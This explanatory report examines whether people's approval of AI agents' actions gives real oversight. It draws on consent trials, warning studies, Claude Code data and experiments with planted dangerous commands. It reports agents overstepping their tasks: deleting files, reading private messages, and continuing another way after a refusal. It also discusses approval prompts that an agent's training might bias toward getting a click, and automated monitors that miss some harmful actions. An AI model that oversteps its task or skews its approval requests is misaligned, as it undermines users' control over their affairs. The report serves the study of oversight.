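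A decision aid goes further than a video by setting out the options and their likely outcomes side by side and helping people work out which outcomes matter to them. *The CORBEL matrix on informed consent in clinical studies* (Colombo, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2021) summarises 14 systematic reviews, including a 2015 Cochrane review by Gillies and colleagues of decision aids for people thinking about joining a trial. Gillies's team found only two trials, with 290 people, and the evidence was of low quality. The effect on knowledge was uncertain, but people who had used an aid regretted their decision slightly less. Researchers have studied aids for choosing between treatments much more, and the man's choice between two policies is more like choosing a treatment than joining a trial.

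### Longer conversations

In the largest trial of extra conversation that Nishimura and colleagues reviewed, an oncology nurse telephoned cancer patients in addition to the usual explanation. Patients who got the call scored 83% on understanding, and the others 66%. Another trial added a conversation with the enrolling doctor for people with HIV and found little difference, 63% against 60%. In Vellore, India, parents of malnourished children scored 73% whether they had individual counselling or a group discussion with a nurse. An extra conversation may help most when it is with a new person, who can notice what the first explanation missed, but six trials are too few to tell.

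A study in Haiti suggests that careful explanation can improve understanding much more. Fitzgerald, Marotte and colleagues (2002), in *Comprehension during informed consent in a less-developed country*, required volunteers for a study of HIV transmission to score at least 12 out of 15 on an oral test before they could enrol. Three of 15 people who had one meeting with a doctor passed (20%), compared with 24 of 30 later volunteers, who had three meetings with a counsellor (80%).

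This study compared earlier and later volunteers, apparently without randomization, and several things changed at once. Mantell (2002) reported that the counsellor was a Haitian social worker who used visual props for the key messages. The improvement could have come from the extra time, the social worker, the props or some difference between the two groups of volunteers.

The groups were also small. A 20% pass rate among 15 people is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 48%, and an 80% pass rate among 30 people with about 61% to 92%. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. The study is decent evidence that many people who would fail after one ordinary explanation could pass after a better one, but it doesn't show which part of the better explanation to copy.

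In *An evaluation of the process of informed consent*, 40% of research staff said time pressure made consent difficult, and 47% thought more time would improve it for participants.

### Tests with feedback and teach-back

In teach-back, the person explaining asks the listener to restate the information, corrects anything wrong or missing, and asks again. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) recommends starting with a sentence such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly", so that the patient doesn't feel tested. It cites a systematic review in which interactive methods, particularly those with feedback or teach-back, seemed to work better than others.

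*Enhancement of Surgical Informed Consent by Addition of Repeat Back* (2010) found a small benefit in a large trial of 575 surgical patients at seven US veterans' hospitals that already used a computer program for consent. Patients whose doctors also asked them to repeat back what they had been told scored 71.4% on a comprehension questionnaire, against 68.2% for the others. The questionnaires had 23 to 26 items, so the gain was less than one extra correct answer. The added step took 2.6 minutes of the doctor's time.

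In *The “teach-back” method improves surgical informed consent and shared decision-making*, Seely, Higgs and colleagues (2022) had student doctors role-play surgeons explaining gallbladder removal to 34 volunteers. Half of the volunteers then restated what they had heard, twice, with corrections in between. They averaged 8.4 out of 10 on a true/false quiz, compared with 7.4 for the others, and their visits took about two and a half minutes longer.

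Teach-back did little for the hardest question, whether changes in bowel habits are common after the operation. Only 5 of the 17 people who did teach-back answered correctly, though nobody in the other group did. The students had asked for "the risks, benefits, and alternatives" in general, and such a broad request can easily miss a particular risk. The retired man might describe the price and the start date well without mentioning floods, so someone would have to ask him about floods directly. *Understanding Informed Consent*, by Romanian researchers, also recommends teach-back for what happens if a patient refuses, which people commonly misunderstand.

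The improvement can last. In a trial that Seely, Higgs and Nigh describe, patients awaiting spinal surgery took a 27-item true/false test, received corrections and then talked with a nurse by phone. They knew more than other patients at admission, at discharge and six months after the operation. But feedback can teach people the answers instead of the subject. Colombo and colleagues note that the five test-and-feedback trials in a 2004 review all improved scores, perhaps partly through rote memorization. If the man gets the flood question wrong and then sees it again in the same words, a correct second answer is very weak evidence that he understands.

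Doctors may use teach-back, which means asking patients to explain information in their own words, less often than they think. One group of trainee doctors believed they used it 60% of the time but actually used it 2.5% of the time. After training, they used it 53% of the time. Software could be programmed to use it every time.

### AI as the explainer

Software explained consent forms before ChatGPT existed. In a small 2009 trial that Nishimura and colleagues reviewed, volunteers who talked to a computerized character scored about as well as those who talked to a person (42% and 39%). People with adequate health literacy did better with either one than by reading the form on their own.

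*Enhancing Patients’ Informed Consent Through AI* (Dababneh, Hébert and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 33 more recent studies, mostly of ChatGPT. In 28 of them, a model answered typical patient questions or drafted a document, and the researchers mostly had experts judge the accuracy of the text or ran a readability formula on it. These studies show that a model can simplify text on request, but not that anyone understood more as a result. In one, ChatGPT lowered the reading level of its answers from twelfth grade to between seventh and eighth grade without losing much quality.

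Readability scores and people's impressions can conflict. In a study of radiation treatment, GPT-4's answers scored very badly on a readability formula, but 94% of patients found them easy to understand. Neither result shows whether the patients could have answered a question about their treatment.

Only five studies in the review had a model take part in the consent process itself, and the best of them measured quite different things:

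- **Coronary angiography, an X-ray of the heart's arteries.** Patients who put their questions to GPT-3 understood the risks significantly better than patients whose doctors explained the procedure. Both groups were about equally satisfied. This is evidence of real comprehension, but the review gives no scores, so the size of the gain is unclear.
- **Vasectomy.** Patients who talked to GPT-4 before their appointment seemed to their clinicians to understand more, with an average rating of 8.8 against 6.7. Their consultations took 7.7 minutes instead of 10.6, leaving out whatever time they had spent with the chatbot.
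- **Knee replacement.** Patients who used ChatGPT were less anxious and more satisfied. Neither of these is a measure of understanding.

Dababneh and colleagues count the vasectomy trial as evidence that AI improves understanding. That seems too generous, because clinicians in the Boston survey were poor judges of what their own patients understood, and the vasectomy clinicians may have known which patients had used the chatbot.

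The models also made mistakes. In one study, 37% of ChatGPT's references were fabricated, and in another, spinal surgeons found serious medical errors in 1.3% of its answers. *Digitalizing informed consent in healthcare* (Goldschmitt, Gleim and colleagues, 2025) concluded that AI was not yet suitable for this work without medical oversight, but its search for studies ended in June 2024. Models have improved greatly since then, so current error rates are probably lower.

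### What the higher scores leave open

More than half of the interventions in Nishimura and colleagues' review used an imaginary study. People who know that nothing will happen to them may read less carefully, or more carefully if they expect a quiz. In the role-play of gallbladder surgery, the researchers told every volunteer to consent, so the experiment couldn't have shown any effect on decisions.

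Most trials also tested people soon after the explanation. The lack of later testing matters less when someone authorizes an agent than when they join a two-year drug trial, because the man mainly needs to understand the switch when he clicks. He should still remember next winter that he has no flood cover, since he might want to buy some before a flood.

Publication bias is another worry. A small trial that finds nothing is easy to leave unpublished, and some of the encouraging results above only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, a p-value below 0.05, with values of 0.048 for the role-play quiz and 0.047 for the vasectomy ratings. If a few similar trials had disappointing results and were not published, the true effects are smaller than they look.

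Better understanding may not change what people do, either. In *Does written informed consent adequately inform surgical patients?*, about 70% of 444 patients said the consent information had no influence on their decision to have surgery. Of the 135 who said it did, three credited mainly the written form, while 90 credited what someone had told them. In Emanuel and colleagues' trial, the three groups didn't differ significantly in how likely they were to join.

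However, a 1998 review that Colombo and colleagues summarise found that people tend to agree less often when they get more information and more time to think. In the one trial where enrolment was lower, doctors had to disclose everything systematically, which also raised comprehension from 62% to 74%.

An unchanged decision isn't necessarily a failure. If the man lives on a hill, he might learn about the flood exclusion and sensibly accept it. A better measure would be whether people reject more of the switches that are bad for them and still accept the good ones. With an agent, researchers could test this by mixing some bad offers in with good ones.

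### The cost in minutes

The table below applies each method to the insurance switch. The times are rough guesses based partly on the trials. Emanuel and colleagues assume that adults read 238 words a minute. Teach-back added about two and a half minutes in both surgical trials, and an ordinary surgical consent conversation took 8 to 12 minutes.

| Method | What the man would get | His time |
|---|---|---|
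| Plainer prompt | About 120 words, starting with the loss of flood cover | 30 seconds |
| Picture | His house under each policy, showing who pays for fire, theft and flood | 1 minute |
| Decision aid | The old policy, the new one and a cheaper one with flood cover, plus a question about how large a loss he could bear | 5 minutes |
| Conversation | A phone call with an independent adviser | 10 minutes, plus any time on hold |
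| Teach-back | The plain prompt, a question about floods, a correction if he needs it, another question, and time for questions of his own | 5 minutes |
| AI explainer | A chat about both policies with a model that didn't choose either | 5 minutes |

Five minutes is reasonable for a decision he makes once a week, since it comes to 4 hours and 20 minutes over a year. If his agent asked for approval fifty times a day, with a five-minute teach-back each time, the extra two and a half minutes per request would alone take more than two hours a day. The approvals would take more than four hours in total, and he would be better off doing the errands himself.

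Suppose he is willing to spend ten minutes a day on approvals. If he divides that time equally among fifty requests, each gets 12 seconds, enough to read about 48 words. If he instead spends five minutes on the insurance switch, the other 49 get about six seconds each, which is too short to be much use. Standing rules or automated review would make more sense for most of those.

The value of a teach-back also depends on what it prevents. If the man's street has a 1% chance of flooding each year and a flood would cost him $50,000, dropping flood cover costs him an average of $500 a year to save $380, a net loss of $120. If teach-back corrects ten people in every 100, as the retest in the earlier example did, and all ten then refuse the switch, it saves an average of $12 per person for five minutes' work, or $144 an hour, not counting the distress of an uninsured flood. If the agent were instead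 asking to rename some files, and a misunderstanding would take a dollar's worth of effort to fix, the same teach-back would be worth $1.20 an hour.

### When the agent explains its own request

Surgeons usually explain the operations they want to perform, so this conflict of interest already exists in medicine. The trials of AI explainers didn't test it, because ChatGPT hadn't chosen the angiogram or the vasectomy and had no task that depended on the patient's agreement. The man's agent has picked the insurance policy and can't complete the switch without his click. If it also writes the approval prompt, it decides how much to tell him about floods.

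This can go wrong without anyone intending to deceive. If a developer trains an agent partly on whether it finishes tasks, or on whether users approve its requests, the training may favor wording that gets more approvals. If people do agree less often when they know more, that wording could easily be less informative. A friendly tone might have a similar effect. One study in Dababneh and colleagues' review found that AI-written leaflets about pain medicines were more positive in tone than traditional ones, and in another, both chatbots left out information about harmful side effects.

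Teach-back doesn't solve this problem, because it only checks whether the man understood what the agent told him. If the agent overlooked the flood exclusion, it won't mention floods in its summary or ask about them in its quiz. The man could get full marks and still lose his flood cover without knowing it. He might also trust the agent more, since volunteers in the role-play trusted their surgeon more after teach-back.

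A second model could read the new policy and check the summary before the man sees it. Suppose the agent leaves out an important exclusion in 5% of its summaries. A checker that catches 90% of these omissions would reduce the figure to 0.5%. A copy of the same model may overlook the same clauses, and if it catches only half of the omissions, the figure would be 2.5%. A model from another company would probably be a better checker, as long as it reads the policy itself and not just the agent's summary.

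In medical research, Emanuel and colleagues point out, ethics boards review the written consent form in advance but can't review what staff will say to each volunteer. If an agent writes a new explanation for every request, nobody can review any of them in advance. One compromise would be to follow the German hospital, where doctors assembled the videos from sequences made beforehand. Developers could likewise prepare explanations for common kinds of consequential action, such as ending an insurance policy, and test them on laypeople before any agent uses them. The agent would fill in the names, dates and prices, but it couldn't remove the description of the cover the person is about to lose. The prepared explanation could also include the flood question, with its correct answer taken from the insurer's own document.

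## Field records of how people answer repeated prompts

People in consent trials know they are being studied, and most are given a single form to read. A person using an AI agent may answer similar prompts dozens of times a day, with nobody watching. The evidence on how people behave in that situation comes from ordinary users of phones and web browsers and from programmers who use AI agents.

### Phones, consent dialogs and browser warnings

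In 2011, Android phones listed the permissions an app requested, such as sending text messages, just before installing it. The owner could accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues, in *Android Permissions* (2012), surveyed 308 Android users online and watched another 25 choose and install apps. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions. Of the people they watched, 42% didn't know that the permissions existed. Only 3% of the survey group correctly answered all three questions about what particular permissions allowed. Still, a fifth of the people they watched could describe a specific time when they had cancelled an installation because of the permissions.

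Those people knew they were in a study. Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to accept?* (2010) comes closer to normal use. They showed 80,000 users of an online privacy tool different versions of a consent dialog. The more it looked like a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it. People were less likely to agree when the wording was polite or the buttons presented the choice as voluntary. Böhme and Köpsell suspect that years of compulsory licence screens had trained people to accept anything similar. If so, the retired man may already have a habit of clicking "Allow" when his agent shows him its first prompt.

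Browser warnings are a more hopeful case. In *Alice in Warningland* (2013), Akhawe and Felt recorded how people responded to 25.4 million warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Some warnings concerned malware (harmful software) or phishing (fake sites that steal passwords). Others, called SSL warnings, appeared when the browser couldn't confirm a private connection to the real website. The table gives the share of warnings that users ignored and continued to the page.

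| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

So people don't click through every warning. Earlier laboratory studies had found higher rates of doing so, with 55% to 80% of participants ignoring a similar Firefox SSL warning. In one of those studies, more than 40% of participants said the laboratory setting had influenced them, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task.

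Almost half of the people who ignored Chrome's SSL warning did so within 1.5 seconds, while the same share of those who left the page took up to 3.5 seconds. Users clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of the warnings. An agent that put the flood exclusion behind a "Learn more" link would therefore hide it from nearly everyone.

### Habituation

Habituation means that people pay less attention to a prompt as it is repeated. Most clicks on "Allow" have no bad consequences, so people learn that reading the prompt takes time and rarely changes anything.

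The Chrome records are consistent with habituation. The most common SSL error made up 56% of the warnings, and people clicked through it 81.8% of the time. Expired certificates made up 17.6% of the warnings, and people clicked through those only 57.4% of the time. They also clicked through the more common error faster. These differences don't prove habituation, because the errors differ in other ways. Akhawe and Felt point out that an expired certificate may surprise people because the site was working normally before.

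Ignoring these warnings was often reasonable. An earlier study found that a fifth of the thousand most popular secure websites triggered false alarms because of configuration errors. Habituation is partly a sensible response to too many prompts, but it leaves people poorly prepared for the rare warning that matters.

An agent's prompts could have the same effect. If the retired man has approved two hundred library renewals and calendar entries in the same grey box, he may approve the insurance switch the same way. *Trained to accept?* suggests that a request to end his cover should at least look different from the others.

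### Why warning design changed the results

Chrome users ignored SSL warnings about twice as often as Firefox users. To find out how much of this gap was due to design, Felt, Almuhimedi and colleagues, in *Experimenting At Scale With Google Chrome's SSL Warning* (2014), randomly showed Chrome users one of seven warnings and recorded 130,754 responses. People ignored the ordinary Chrome warning 67.9% of the time and a copy of Firefox's warning 56.1% of the time. The researchers estimated that design, including a final dialog that only the real Firefox had, explained between a third and a half of the gap.

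Some popular ideas for getting people's attention failed. Adding a picture of a policeman made no useful difference (68.9%). The Firefox copy required a second click to continue, and 98% of people who made the first click also made the second. But about 15% of the people who reached Firefox's final dialog, which gave more technical detail, turned back there.

Google then redesigned the warning more thoroughly, removing technical terms, making the safe choice a bright blue button and hiding the unsafe one, a grey link, behind "Advanced" (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, *Improving SSL Warnings*, 2015). After its release, the share of warnings that people obeyed rose from 37% to 62%. But in surveys with 7,537 responses, the new text improved people's understanding only of the source of the threat, and only slightly, while overall comprehension remained low.

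So design can change people's decisions without improving their understanding much. This was acceptable for SSL warnings because leaving a page rarely does harm, and refusing something seems to require less understanding than permitting it. The insurance switch is harder because neither answer is right for everyone. A bright button marked "Keep my old policy" would protect people by the river, but it would cost people on the hill $380 a year.

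A company could also use design to get more approvals. In *Designing Consent* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and Lin randomly varied the cookie banners that ask people to accept online tracking. People accepted all cookies more than half the time even when the design didn't steer them. When some options took extra clicks, many people switched to whichever option was easier to reach. An extra click had barely deterred Chrome users, perhaps because they wanted to see a particular page, whereas many people may have no strong view about cookies and just want the banner to go away.

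### Approvals and rejections in Claude Code

The closest thing to a field record for AI agents is the usage data Anthropic published for Claude Code in August 2026, which shows that users approved 97% of individual prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%. The rate may have risen because users became less careful, because the agent got better at proposing sensible actions, or because the mix of prompts changed.

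A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most requests are safe, as Anthropic accepts. Suppose 30 of 1,000 prompts ask for something the user ought to refuse. A user who reads every prompt and refuses exactly those 30 has the same 97% approval rate as one who refuses 30 at random, but the second user stops only about one of the bad actions. Researchers need to know which requests were dangerous to tell these users apart, so Anthropic also planted a dangerous command among the prompts of 1,053 paid testers.

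The rate also depends on which decisions the software counts. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one suspicious site but visits a second one nine times. Firefox remembered people's exceptions by default, so it would record one ignored warning out of two, or 50%. Chrome showed the warning on every visit, so it would record nine out of ten, or 90%. In Claude Code, an action that the user's rules already allow produces no prompt, so it isn't counted in the 97%. If each of those actions counted as an approval, the rate would be higher.

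Many users had written very broad rules. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that let some commands run without asking them. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program written in a general programming language such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. It is unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who had written rules. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. If they are shares of rule writers, about half did, or roughly a quarter of all users.

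62% of users had at some point bypassed the permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks bypassed. These settings are better evidence than the 97% that people had given up on reviewing individual actions, because people can't review requests they never see. A programmer might reasonably skip the prompts, though, when the agent is working on a spare copy of a project in a sandbox.

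### Why people reject more plans

When Claude presented a plan, users rejected it 39% of the time, compared with 3% for individual actions. This shows that users don't approve everything the agent puts in front of them. A plan usually describes the work in ordinary sentences and comes before the work begins, when changing course is easy. A prompt to approve a single action may show a line of code and come halfway through a task the user wants finished.

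The contrast is less dramatic if we count by task, because one task can involve many prompts. Suppose a task has 16 prompts, and the user has a 3% chance of rejecting each one, independently of the others. The chance of at least one rejection during the task is

1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39

which is the same as the rejection rate for plans. Anthropic doesn't report how many prompts a typical task has, so the users may push back about as often per task either way.

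The figures also don't show why people rejected plans. A programmer might reject one because he prefers a different method or forgot to mention something. Such a rejection is useful, but it isn't evidence that he would have noticed a harmful step. People who ask an agent for a plan may also be more careful than average, or have harder tasks.

Even so, plan approval looks promising for laypeople. The retired man could read "I will find cheaper insurance and switch you to it tonight" and reply that he wants to keep the same cover. He probably couldn't object to losing flood cover if the plan didn't mention it.

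### The comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with automated review in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model then rated how harmful the agent's actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live company database, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. The gap persisted at every severity level Anthropic tested.

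This comparison wasn't randomized. Automated review was still optional, so the people who chose it may have been more experienced or have given the agent safer work. The manual sessions may also have included actions no human saw, because in manual mode a broad rule allowing Python lets a program run without a prompt. Automated review ignores such rules and checks the program. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the harmful actions a person had approved.

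Looking only at flagged sessions can also make one approval method appear safer than another when the two are equally safe. Suppose manual approval and automated review each produce 63 seriously harmful sessions in 100,000, and the safety system flags all of them. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of those are seriously harmful. If it flags 2,625 automated-review sessions, perhaps because it reacts to milder problems there, the share is 2.4%, and automated review appears more than twice as safe. To rule this out, we would need the total number of sessions of each kind and how many the system flagged.

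Anthropic published the figures in its announcement of Claude Code's new default, where it was justifying a change to its own product. They may still be accurate, but the company chose the comparison and built the automated reviewer it was evaluating.

Anthropic was more guarded in the earlier account. Its automated reviewer let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that staff examined, the reviewer identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For instance, someone who says "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to the agent overwriting the project's history. Anthropic said that automated review was much better than no checks, but arguably worse than carefully reading every prompt. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

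Anthropic scheduled the extension of automated review to most Claude apps for late October. The change affects many people who don't program, but the usage figures all came from Claude Code.

### Reports of damaged and leaked files

Usage figures show how often people approve, but not what happens when approval fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, about agents that misused files or could be made to. Of these, 158 involved confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. Among cases where the report made clear whether the damage could be repaired, 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

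Zhong and colleagues judged that failures in user review had contributed to 105 of the 290 cases. The most common failure, in 80 cases, was that the user had let actions go ahead without prompts, often by switching on what programmers call "YOLO mode". In 31 cases, the prompt hadn't given the user enough information. Some cases involved both failures. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

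The uninformative prompts were a problem even for people who read them. A request to run a file called "setup.py" looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the file contains, and it could do almost anything. Zhong and colleagues argue that prompts show commands when users need to know their effects. They built a file system that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen which files it has altered or deleted. This would probably help laypeople too, because "deletes 400 photos" is easier to understand than the command that does it. It would not help with actions outside the computer, such as cancelling a policy.

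We can't estimate how often user review fails from the 105 cases, because people post about disasters but rarely report that a prompt worked. Most of the reports came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. An AI agent also labelled the causes, though the researchers had labelled the first 100 reports themselves and reviewed the agent's work.

### What programmers say they do

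Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permission requests.

| Statement about permission requests | Share of the 107 |
|---|---|
| Reads them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
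| Checks requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely | 76.6% |
| Checks unexpected requests more closely | 63.6% |
| Refuses blanket permission and prefers to be asked each time | 22.4% |

The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and people tend to overrate their carefulness, so carelessness is probably more common than they reported. But a person can approve nearly everything and still slow down for a deletion, which may be the best anyone can do with hundreds of requests. That approach depends on recognising which requests deserve a closer look.

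In the interviews, practitioners gave some reasons for approving requests without reading them. One had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Another said that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of using an agent. A third, with a deadline in three hours, planned to read nothing and test the result afterwards.

Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference. If the retired man clicks "Allow" on thirty small purchases because he is tired of the prompts, an agent that learns standing rules from his past answers could wrongly infer that he no longer wants to be asked about money.

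Refusals can be ambiguous too. One practitioner refused several requests from a programming agent, which then stopped asking and continued the task another way. He couldn't tell whether the new method was consistent with his refusals. He might have meant "not with that command" or "not at all", and the prompt gave him no way to say which. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting people reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

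### How laypeople might differ

Nearly all the evidence on AI agents in this section comes from people who write software. They can often read a command, and many keep earlier versions of their work, so they may lose only an hour's work to a mistake. Yet almost half of the practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said they understood their agents' behaviour only partly or not at all. Laypeople would probably understand less, and for that reason these records are likely to overstate how well approval would protect them.

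Laypeople may pay more attention to prompts than programmers do. Akhawe and Felt found signs that technically skilled people ignore warnings more often. Firefox users on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, ignored 18.2% of malware warnings and 34.8% of phishing warnings, compared with 7.1% and 8.9% for Windows users. The pattern was reversed for Chrome's malware warnings. Programmers may also see far more prompts than someone who uses an agent for household errands, so they have more chance to become habituated. A layperson might therefore approve fewer than 97% of requests, at least for the first few weeks.

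Everyday requests can also be easier to understand than commands. Most people know what "pay $40 to the plumber" means, but even a good programmer may struggle with a long line of code. The insurance prompt is harder than it looks, though, because people can easily see the saving but not the value of flood cover.

The programmers' records probably overstate how well laypeople recognise a harmful request and may overstate how quickly they approve requests. The first error seems more important, because someone who reads a prompt slowly but doesn't know what he is giving up may still click "Allow", or refuse a good offer because the wording alarmed him.

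## Controlled experiments on approving AI agents' actions

In an experiment, researchers can decide in advance which requests people should refuse, which the records of programmers' approvals don't show. They give the agent a task, then add actions that the task doesn't call for or commands that nobody should want. Several teams ran experiments like this in 2025 and 2026, and one team recruited only people from outside the software industry.

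### A simulated day with seven extra actions

In August 2026, Yan recruited American adults through an online testing service, paid them $10 each and excluded anyone who worked in software. The final analysis included 113 people, who supervised an imaginary assistant through one day. It sorted email and calendar entries in the morning, arranged a trip to the airport in the afternoon and finished the travel plans in the evening.

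The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were part of the job, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass. Everyone saw the same plain descriptions, which gave the amount, recipient or data involved.

Each person worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Prompts for everything.** The person allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review.** A model let eight required actions through and left the other ten to the person. All seven overreach actions were among those ten.
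- **Standing rules.** Before the day began, the person chose "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five required actions, such as looking up a travel time, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

| | Prompts for everything | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
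| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions stopped | 142 of 238 (60%) | 166 of 308 (54%) | 97 of 245 (40%) |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules stopped the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, the share they stopped was 20 percentage points lower than among people who saw every prompt (95% confidence interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points lower than in the automated-review group (3 to 26). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Nearly all the required actions went ahead in every group.

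Automated review removed routine prompts but didn't make people better at judging the rest, at least in a session of about ten minutes. The model in this experiment could only allow an action or pass it on, so only people could block actions. Their instructions said that the assistant would ask about actions it was unsure about, and seven of their ten prompts were overreach. They still approved 46% of the overreach, slightly more than the people who had to answer all 18 prompts.

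The next table shows how often people approved each extra action when a prompt asked them about it.

| Overreach action | Prompts for everything | Automated review | Standing rules (people who chose "ask") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
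| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |
| All seven | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Almost everyone allowed the call to the airport, which has no downside and might be useful. A third of the people who saw every prompt allowed the assistant to read private messages or permanently delete a work record, which is harder to explain because the day's tasks required neither.

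### Why the standing rules decided so little

The 35 people in the standing-rules group wrote 140 rules. Of these, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "do it automatically", so only 26 settled anything in advance. As a result, people still got a prompt for most of the overreach actions. Of the 148 that went ahead, people had approved 133 at the prompt, and 15 ran automatically.

People often chose "ask" even when they seemed to have a firm view. Before the simulated day, everyone answered two questions about each kind of action. In 22 cases, a member of this group answered "never" to both or "do it automatically" to both, but in only 11 of those cases did the person set the matching rule. For private information, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions and nothing useful, but only 10 of the 35 chose it. People couldn't foresee the day's requests, though, so they had a decent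 reason to keep the decision open.

The reason this group then approved so much is less clear. The last column of the table leaves out people who had chosen "never", who were presumably the most cautious, but this can't explain the whole gap. If we count every "never" as a refusal and every automatic permission as an approval, 60% of the overreach actions still went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group with prompts for everything. Haste doesn't seem to explain the gap either, since the standing-rules group spent about nine seconds on each prompt and the other group about eight. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't test this.

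Yan suggests that software should show people which requests an "ask" rule would send back to them, and should offer narrower rules based on their past answers, such as allowing messages to one particular person. For reversible actions, a short countdown could let the user cancel. In the retired man's case, a narrow rule such as "Never end an insurance policy unless the new one covers the same things" would have stopped the switch without a prompt.

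People in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, and their ratings didn't differ reliably. A survey of users' sense of control would therefore have missed a 20-point difference in how much overreach they stopped. Similarly, patients' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to how much they understood.

The experiment has several weaknesses. Participants' own money, messages and files were not at stake, so they may have approved access they would refuse in real life. Yan randomly assigned the first 100 people who finished, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group because it was small. Among the 94 randomized participants who remained after exclusions, the gap from the group with prompts for everything was 25 points, so the later recruits didn't create the result. But only 16 of the 94 had standing rules, when equal random assignment would have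 produced about 31. More people may have abandoned that version, which had an extra step, and those who stayed may have differed from those who left. Yan is also the sole author, so the labels "required" and "overreach" rest largely on one person's judgement.

### The approval ratio

An approval is a formality if the person would have given it whatever the prompt proposed. We can measure how close a group comes to this with the approval ratio:

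approval ratio = share of wanted actions approved ÷ share of unwanted actions approved

In Yan's group that was prompted for every action, people approved 94.1% of the required actions and 40.3% of the overreaching ones, a ratio of about 2.3. A ratio of 1 would mean that people approved unwanted actions as readily as wanted ones, so their approval would not help distinguish the two. The group had only 34 people, so the true ratio could easily be 2 or 2.8.

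The ratio measures how much an approval should change the odds that an action was required. The assistant proposed 11 required actions for every 7 extra ones, so the odds started at about 1.6 to 1. An approval multiplies these odds by 2.3, making them 3.7 to 1. Extra actions therefore made up 39% of what the assistant proposed and 21% of what people approved.

Refusals were much more informative than approvals. People refused about 60% of the actions that went beyond the task but only 6% of those it required. An agent should therefore give more weight to "Deny" than to "Allow".

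The ratio was 4.6 for the public post but only 1.07 for the call to the airport, where approval was close to automatic. In the automated-review group, people saw only three of the required actions and approved about 89% of those, for a ratio of 1.9. In the standing-rules group, the ratio at the prompts can't have been higher than 1.5, because people approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw.

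The insurance switch shows how understanding affects the ratio. In the invented figures used earlier, 80 of 100 people on a hill and 38 of 100 beside a river accepted the switch. If the switch is good for the first group and bad for the second, the ratio is about 2.1. People who missed the flood exclusion accepted equally often in both places, so their ratio was 1. People who noticed it accepted 80% of the time on the hill and 20% by the river, for a ratio of 4. A company could measure the ratio without quizzing anyone.

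The ratio shouldn't be read alone. Someone who approves 10% of wanted actions and 1% of unwanted ones has a ratio of 10, but their agent would get hardly anything done.

### A planted dangerous command

Anthropic ran a much larger experiment on programming, with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers believed they were in a general coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated reviewer.

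The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the person and the reviewer disagreed, and from this we can work out the rest:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated reviewer allowed it | 6 | 110 |

The bottom row shows that the testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the reviewer model let through, about 5%. Using both checks would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only a few well-chosen requests might do better, although fewer prompts didn't help in Yan's experiment.

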